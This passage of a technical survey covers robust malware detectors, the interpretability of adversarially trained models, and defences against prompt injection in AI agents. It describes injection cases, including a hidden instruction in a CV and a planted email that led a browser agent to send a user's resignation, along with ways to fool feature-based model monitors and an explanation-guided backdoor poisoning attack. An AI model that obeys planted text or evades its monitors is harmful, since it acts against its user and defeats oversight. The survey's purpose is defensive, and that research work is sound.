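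Microsoft adopted this arrangement in its Defender antivirus in late 2018. It says that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of its monotone models blocks malware that its other models miss. The company also describes attackers who got trusted certificates by impersonating real businesses and used them to sign malware such as the LockerGoga ransomware. A detector that treated every valid signature as hard to obtain would be vulnerable to such attackers. Incer and colleagues had accepted signatures only from well-known companies that had never signed malware in their data, while Microsoft's monotone models do not use signatures.

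### Features can break the guarantee

Gimenez and colleagues prove that a monotone classifier resists every allowed change if those changes can never lower any of its features. They also prove a converse, that any detector with this resistance can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. A designer who wants the guarantee therefore needs a detector that is monotone in some set of features, but can choose those features.

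Many standard features are unsuitable. EMBER, a common feature set for Windows programs, includes the proportion of each byte value in the file. If 100 bytes in a file of 1,000 have a suspicious value, the proportion is 10%. An attacker can halve it to 5% by appending 1,000 other bytes, without removing anything.

Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 malware samples. The table shows the share of samples that no attack got past the detector. Detection is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 50%.

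| Model | EMBER: detection | EMBER: withstood attacks | 40 chosen features: detection | 40 chosen features: withstood attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |

With EMBER's features, the monotone models were less accurate than the ordinary models and no more robust. With 40 features chosen because attackers can't easily lower them, no attack succeeded against the monotone models, but they detected malware poorly. The ordinary models did nearly as well against the attacks and were much more accurate, so a defender might prefer them. However, each attack was limited to 60 seconds, and an attacker with more time might do better.

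ERDALT, the same researchers' framework, learns suitable features from examples of attacks. An attacker might replace the Windows function CreateFile with the equivalent CreateFileEx, which lowers one count and raises another. ERDALT can learn to use the sum of the two counts, which stays the same. ERDALT withstood attacks on 96.0% of samples, with a detection score of 93.0%. It would be certifiably robust only if its training data included every effect the attacker's changes could have on the features, so in practice it is an empirical defence.

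### MalSets

Monotone detectors lose accuracy because they can't count anything as evidence that an app is harmless. Herzog and colleagues reduced this loss with MalSets, a detector for Android apps that works in four steps:

1. A text encoder, an existing model that represents text as numbers, turns each string extracted from the app into 3,072 numbers. A string might be a permission or a web address.
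2. A small neural network turns these into 200 numbers for each string.
3. Max-pooling goes through the 200 positions and keeps the highest value that any of the app's strings has in each.
4. The output layer multiplies these maxima by weights that can't be negative, and adds them up.

Suppose there are only two positions, with weights 3 and 2, and the detector flags any total above 3. An app has two strings, with values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6). The maxima are 0.9 and 0.6, so the score is

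$$3 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.6 = 3.9,$$

and the detector flags the app. Adding a string with values (0.3, 0.2) changes nothing, because neither number is a new maximum. Adding one with values (0.1, 0.8) raises the score to 4.3. No added string can bring it below 3.9.

The guarantee requires both a non-negative output layer and pooled values that additions can't lower. Max-pooling provides such values, and so does summing each position across the strings, because the small network never produces negative numbers. A version that used sums also withstood every attack in the tests, though its F1 was about two points lower. Without the restriction on the output layer, a white-box attacker succeeded 96.5% of the time by raising maxima that the layer treated as signs of a harmless app. Restricting only the output layer of DeepDrebin, an older neural network, didn't help, because added features could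 still cancel malicious ones in its earlier layers.

The text encoder helps with accuracy because it lets the detector use every string in an app, including strings that first appeared after training. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues found that this affects 32% of malware when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, and 3% when it uses every string.

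The researchers tested MalSets with the same monthly updates and 30-month test period as the detectors they trained on attacked malware. For the results below, they trained without attacked samples and tested against five attacks, ranging from random additions to a white-box search.

| Detector | F1, no attack | White-box attack success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100.0% |
| DeepDrebin, all weights non-negative | 13.1 | 0.0% |
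| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0.0% |
| MalSets without the output restriction | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0.0% |

None of the five attacks evaded MalSets. This follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the researchers built it correctly. The F1 scores are more informative. MalSets scores 25 points above the fully non-negative DeepDrebin and about the same as the unprotected one, but nearly 10 points below the best unprotected version.

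Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attackers add code and whether the defender learns from it. When attackers altered all the new malware and none of it entered training, the unprotected version's F1 fell to 2.3. When analysts could label the altered samples for the monthly updates, its F1 was 36.7 or 30.3, depending on the attacker's strategy. MalSets stayed at 38.4 throughout, which is safer but still low.

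The guarantee assumes that the string-extraction software still finds everything it found before the attack. Removing code can break this assumption, and so can obfuscation, which disguises code without changing what it does. For example, malware could store a web address in scrambled form and reassemble it while running, so that the original string disappears. Herzog and colleagues' threat model excludes both removal and obfuscation.

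*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compares monotone detectors with neural networks trained to resist both insertions and deletions. The monotone detectors had stronger proven protection against insertions, but the neural networks better resisted attackers who could make any change.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

An attacker can reword a prompt injection in any number of ways, so neither a distance limit nor a ban on deletions describes the threat well. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that we may never be able to prevent these attacks completely.

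SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the instruction and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model receives both the request and the hidden instruction as text.

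Developers can train a model to prioritise its user's instructions, or mark which text is data, but the underlying technology doesn't enforce these distinctions. David C's argument explains why these methods have no guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often they fail. GPT-5.6's low failure rates against GPT-Red's direct injections show that training can make some failures rare.

David C recommends designing the system on the assumption that an attacker may deceive the model. Ordinary program code should then limit what the model can do, much as the answer filter in the last section blocked secrets whatever the model wrote. One simple rule, which David C takes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model that reads text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. If $A_{\text{user}}$ is the set of actions the user may take, and $A_1,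 \dots, A_k$ are the sets allowed to the people whose text the model has read, the agent may take only the actions in

$$A_{\text{user}} \cap A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_k.$$

As with a monotone detector, adding text can't help the attacker here, because each new source can only shrink the set of allowed actions.

This would have stopped the attack in which a planted email got OpenAI's browser agent to send the user's resignation. Strangers can't send email from the user's account, so the agent would have lost that ability as soon as it read the stranger's message. The agent might still have treated the false instructions as genuine, but it couldn't have carried them out.

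The rule also makes the agent less useful. An agent that reads an invoice from a supplier couldn't then pay it, even if the user asked it to. The developer could have the agent ask for the user's approval, but people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. The rule limits the agent most when the user wants its actions to depend on outside text, as with the online to-do lists on which AutoDojo's attacks worked best.

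Other designs try to keep more of the agent's usefulness. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH with one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. Their system, CaMeL (2025), limits the effects untrusted text can have. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues followed the same year with a set of architectures for different situations. David C gives no figures for how many attacks these designs stop or how many ordinary tasks they prevent.

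One way to restrict an agent is to fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user wants to compare three hotels, the plan might be to open each hotel's page, copy the price and put the three prices in a table. Text on a hotel's page then can't add a step, such as sending an email, but it can still give a false price, because the agent copies whatever price it finds.

All such restrictions depend on the surrounding software tracking where each piece of text came from, including notes that the agent saved earlier from a web page. Blocking email won't prevent a leak if the developer forgets that an agent can also leak data by opening a web address that contains it. The restrictions also do nothing about jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user and already has the user's privileges.

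David C therefore also advises developers to log the agent's actions and investigate failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts before an injection works. David C suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

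## Does robustness make models easier to interpret?

A proof that a detector withstands added code does not explain why the detector flagged a particular app. Some researchers nevertheless expect robust models to be easier to understand than ordinary ones. Whether they are right depends on what "interpretable" means.

For an image model, interpretability often means that the input gradient, which attacks such as PGD follow, looks sensible to people. The gradient might pick out the outline of a dog. For a malware detector, interpretability usually means that an explanation helps an analyst judge an alert, for example by naming the permission that made an app look malicious. For researchers who study the inside of neural networks, it means that they can identify the features a model has learned, such as one that responds to fur, and trace how the model uses them.

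A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, its gradient may outline the dog even though no single unit responds to anything a person could name. Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, suggest measuring interpretability by the amount of information that helps users understand a system's decisions. However, it is hard to know which information helps. A complete printout of a million weights, for instance, would be useless to an analyst.

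### What robust image models respond to

Since the input gradient has one number for each pixel, a researcher can display it as a picture. For an ordinary network, this picture usually looks like random speckle. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) found that for adversarially trained networks it follows the edges and outlines of the object, although nobody had trained the networks to produce readable gradients. Large attacks on these networks, unlike those on ordinary ones, often produced images that looked like the wrong class to a person too.

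The linear margin example suggests an explanation. Adversarial training makes a model give less weight to evidence that a small change to the input can fake. Only a large change can alter the remaining evidence, and people can see large changes.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, made the link more precise. They measured how well an image $x$ lines up with the gradient $g$ of the model's score:

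$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|}.$$

For a linear classifier without a constant term, $g$ is the list of weights, and $\alpha(x)$ is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. If an image has two pixels, with values 3 and 4, the boundary is 5 away when the weights are in the same proportion as the pixels, but only 3 away when the classifier ignores the second pixel. Alignment and robustness are therefore the same thing for such a classifier. Etmann and colleagues found that the two also tend to rise together in neural networks, but the networks' non-linearity weakened this tendency.

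High alignment means that the gradient resembles the image, but not necessarily that it shows what the model relies on. For example, a gradient that copied the photograph, background included, would get the highest possible score for that image.

### Fragile patterns that really do predict

If robust networks respond to outlines, ordinary ones must be using something else as well. It could be meaningless quirks of the network, or it could be patterns that people don't notice but that really do predict the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*:

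1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they picked a class at random and changed the image slightly so that the network assigned it to that class.
3. They gave the image the new class as its label. A picture of a frog might now have the label "truck", though it still looked like a frog.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

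To a person, nearly all the new training data looks mislabelled. If the changes were meaningless, the new network should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a harder version, every class got the label of the next class, so the label never matched the visible object. A network trained on that data still scored 43.7%.

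The small changes must therefore contain patterns that help classify ordinary photographs, so an explanation of an ordinary network limited to what people can see will leave out part of what the network uses.

### More features than dimensions

A rival explanation concerns how networks represent features. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the number of dimensions. A network with one dimension for each feature could keep all its features apart, but many networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. For example, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that a common image network computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers.

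Each feature then corresponds to a direction, and some of the directions must overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with length 1, the network's activity is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active at once. But if 20 features each overlap with "truck" by 0.05 and an attacker raises each by 0.5, the reading for "truck" goes up by $20 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, even though the attacker has added nothing that looks like a truck.

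Superposition also makes a network hard to interpret, because a single unit helps represent many unrelated features. If adversarial training reduced superposition, it could make the network both more robust and easier to interpret. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that as superposition developed, very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They hesitated to say how much this explains adversarial examples in practice.

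Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether packing more features into a network makes it easier to attack, and whether adversarial training reduces the packing. Their small network had to pass 100 features through 20 units and reconstruct them. When features appeared more rarely, the network packed more of them into the same space and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In one comparison, an ordinary network had, on average, about twice as much interference between features as a robust one.

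For a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody knows the true features or how to control their packing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and reconstructs the first network's activity from a few of them at a time. With the same number of active features, it reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but the evidence is indirect, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that a person can interpret the features.

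Stevinson and colleagues' experiments give the clearest support for interference as a cause. They built an artificial task in which the right answer could be recalculated exactly after every attack. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. When it had to represent 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the attacks that PGD found matched those predicted from the overlaps with a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions scored 0).

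Gorton and Lewis also suggest that attacks transfer because networks arrange their features in similar ways. Only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another when the training data left networks free to arrange their features differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network. This might also help explain the relabelling experiment. They suggest that the small changes contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right, so a new network could learn something real from them.

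The evidence from photographs is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final classification. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted the attacks' side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues therefore say that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they do not claim that it is necessary. They leave the question of how superposition responds to adversarial training for future work.

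The two accounts can both be true. An earlier study by Adam Elimadi, an independent researcher, attributed the fall in superposition under adversarial training to networks representing fewer features, and found that most of the dropped features were fragile. But Elimadi also cites *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) for the opposite possibility, that adversarial training can expand a model's set of features.

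### A robust language model

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports a more direct test on a language model. Elimadi continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the same billion tokens of text. One copy got ordinary training, while the other also trained on PGD attacks that altered the numbers representing each token. Afterwards, an attack of this kind raised the robust model's loss by 0.362 and the ordinary model's by 1.642.

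The comparison uses a simple task, which is to continue sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". Both models got more than 99% right, so a difference inside them can't simply mean that one had lost the ability.

By some measures, the robust model was simpler than the ordinary one. A sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features reconstructed its activity with 2.65% less error. On the name task, 1,196 of these features were active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary model.

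Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind the behaviour, meaning the connections inside the model that produce it. His program kept the most important connections and gave all the others the values they would have if the names were swapped. If $Y$ is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, the share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers is

$$F = \frac{Y_{\text{circuit}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{normal}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}}.$$

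For example, if the preference is 4 normally and $-4$ with swapped names, the swap lowers it by 8 points. If it is 2 with only the circuit intact, the circuit recovers 6 of those 8 points, or 75%. The table shows how many of the model's 32,491 connections were enough. The program tried only certain sizes, so the true minimum may be somewhat lower.

| Share of the behaviour recovered | Ordinary model | Robust model |
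|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A nearly complete account of the behaviour was much simpler in the robust model, though a rough account was not. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust models that Elimadi trained and in a pair trained on different text. This advantage matters most to someone checking for rare or hidden behaviour, who can't ignore the last few per cent. Even so, no person could read 2,000 connections to understand how a model picks a name.

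The study doesn't settle whether adversarially trained language models have more interpretable internal features. Counting features and connections doesn't show whether people can tell what they mean. GPT-2 Small is also very small by current standards, and the two models performed equally well only on the name task. On a second task, about which years come after a given year, the robust model used fewer features but also performed worse, so it may have used fewer because it was doing less of the task.

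The attacks used in training changed numbers inside the model in ways that may not correspond to any text an attacker could write. Training on real prompt injections, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, therefore might not simplify a model in the same way. A developer could test this by training two copies of a larger model, only one of them on injections, and asking people who don't know which is which to describe each copy's features.

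### The features behind an alert

An analyst examining a suspicious Android app needs less than a full account of the detector. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, who introduced the linear detector Drebin in 2014, wanted its verdicts to come with explanations. Each feature's contribution to the score is its weight. To explain an alert, Drebin sorts these contributions and turns the largest into short sentences.

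Suppose a torch app scores $+4$. Permission to send text messages contributes 1.6, reading the phone's identity number 1.1, a particular web address 0.9, and everything else 0.4. The top three features account for nine-tenths of the score, and the analyst can ask why a torch needs to send messages. The contributions add up exactly to the score, but they don't prove that the app is malicious, since a feature may get a high weight only because it was common in the malware used for training.

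Adding harmless-looking code doesn't make this explanation wrong, but once the total falls below the threshold, the detector raises no alert and the analyst never sees the list.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues designed Sec-SVM to make such attacks harder (*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*). It is a linear detector like Drebin, but its training caps the size of every weight, so an attacker has to add more features. The cap also lengthens the explanation, so an analyst has to read more of the list to understand the same alert. With a cap of 0.5, a score of $+4$ requires at least eight contributing features, and the top three can account for at most 1.5 points.

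In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) asked whether this pattern is general. They compared five kinds of detector on two datasets and measured how evenly each detector's explanations distributed importance across features. Detectors with more even explanations tended to be more robust. The link was strong for explanation methods that account for which features an app has, but the plain gradient did not reliably indicate robustness.

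This helps someone choose a detector, but explanations don't guarantee robustness. Herzog and colleagues tested several attacks that could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app. Random additions got past Drebin 66.8% of the time and past Sec-SVM 68.5% of the time. When the random attacker knew which features the detectors used, it succeeded 97.0% of the time against Drebin and 99.6% against Sec-SVM. Another attack did slightly worse against Sec-SVM (72.9%) than against Drebin (78.4%), and the remaining two always succeeded against both.

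Robust image models seem to show the opposite pattern. Elimadi cites 2020 work by Chalasani and colleagues in which adversarially trained image networks had explanations concentrated on fewer pixels. The difference probably comes from the threat model. In the linear margin example, the attacker could move every feature slightly, so the defender did best by relying on the one strong feature. An attacker who can add only $k$ features to an app lowers a linear score with weights $w_i$ by at most $k \max_i |w_i|$, so the defender does better by keeping every weight small. Robustness can therefore make explanations shorter or longer, depending on the attacks the defender prepares for.

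### Who set the maximum?

The max-pooling in MalSets might provide a convenient way to explain its scores. Each of the 200 positions takes its maximum from one string, which Herzog and colleagues call that position's witness. Since the score is a weighted sum of the maxima, a program could credit each one to its witness and add up the credits.

In the earlier example with two positions, the weights were 3 and 2, and the app's strings had the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6). The first string is the witness for the first position and gets $3 \times 0.9 = 2.7$ points. The second string is the witness for the second position and gets $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ points. These add up to the whole score of 3.9, apart from any constant term.

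An analyst could see from this which strings set the score, but the credits can mislead. Suppose a third string has the values (0.85, 0). It isn't a witness, so it gets no credit. But if someone deleted the first string, the third would take its place and the score would fall by only 0.15, not 2.7. The list of witnesses may also be long, since the typical app has 199 strings and up to 200 strings can be witnesses. The list also wouldn't explain why a string got a high value, because that depends on a text encoder and a neural network whose 200 outputs have no names.

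The guarantee about the score doesn't extend to the explanation either. If an attacker adds a string with the values (0.95, 0.65) to this app, the score rises to 4.15 and the detector still flags it. But the new string becomes the witness for both positions, so the analyst would see only the attacker's decoy and none of the strings that revealed the malware. In Herzog and colleagues' experiments, typically about a third of the available pieces of harmless code replaced at least one witness. A program could partly deal with this by also listing the runners-up.

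Herzog and colleagues used the internal units of their detectors to explain failures, though for designers rather than analysts. They sorted DeepDrebin's units by whether they generally raised or lowered the malware score. A white-box attack cut the activity of the score-raising units from 28% to 13%. In the version of MalSets with an unrestricted output layer, the same attack left the score-raising units unchanged, so the designers could see that the output layer needed fixing. Neither model was robust, so the example is better evidence that studying attacks is useful than that robustness makes models easier to understand.

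Herzog and colleagues report no test of explanations with analysts. In such a test, analysts would judge both correct and false alerts, some with explanations and some without, and researchers would measure their speed and accuracy. The false alerts are essential because a plausible list of reasons could make analysts more willing to believe a wrong verdict. The test should also include apps with decoys. It could also check Rjoub and colleagues' suggestion that models that explain their decisions can reduce false alarms.

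### Explanations as a target and a tool

Attackers can also change the explanations of other models' predictions without changing the predictions themselves. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou made tiny changes to images that moved the highlighted region but left the predicted class the same. Li, Srinivas and colleagues similarly found that small changes to a text could alter which features activated in a sparse autoencoder, often with little effect on the language model itself. A company that used such features to monitor its model would need to test the monitor against adaptive attackers, as it would any other detector.

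Accurate explanations can also help attackers. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021) used them to plan a poisoning attack. They used SHAP to estimate how much each feature pushes a verdict towards malicious or harmless. From these estimates they chose a combination of features and values as a trigger, and put it into harmless files of the kind that security companies collect for training.

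The files were harmless, so their labels were correct. A detector trained on them learned to treat the trigger as strong evidence that a file was safe, and the attacker could then add the trigger to malware. The attack worked on detectors for Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps. Keeping a detector's explanations secret would give only limited protection, because an attacker can train a surrogate model and run SHAP on that.
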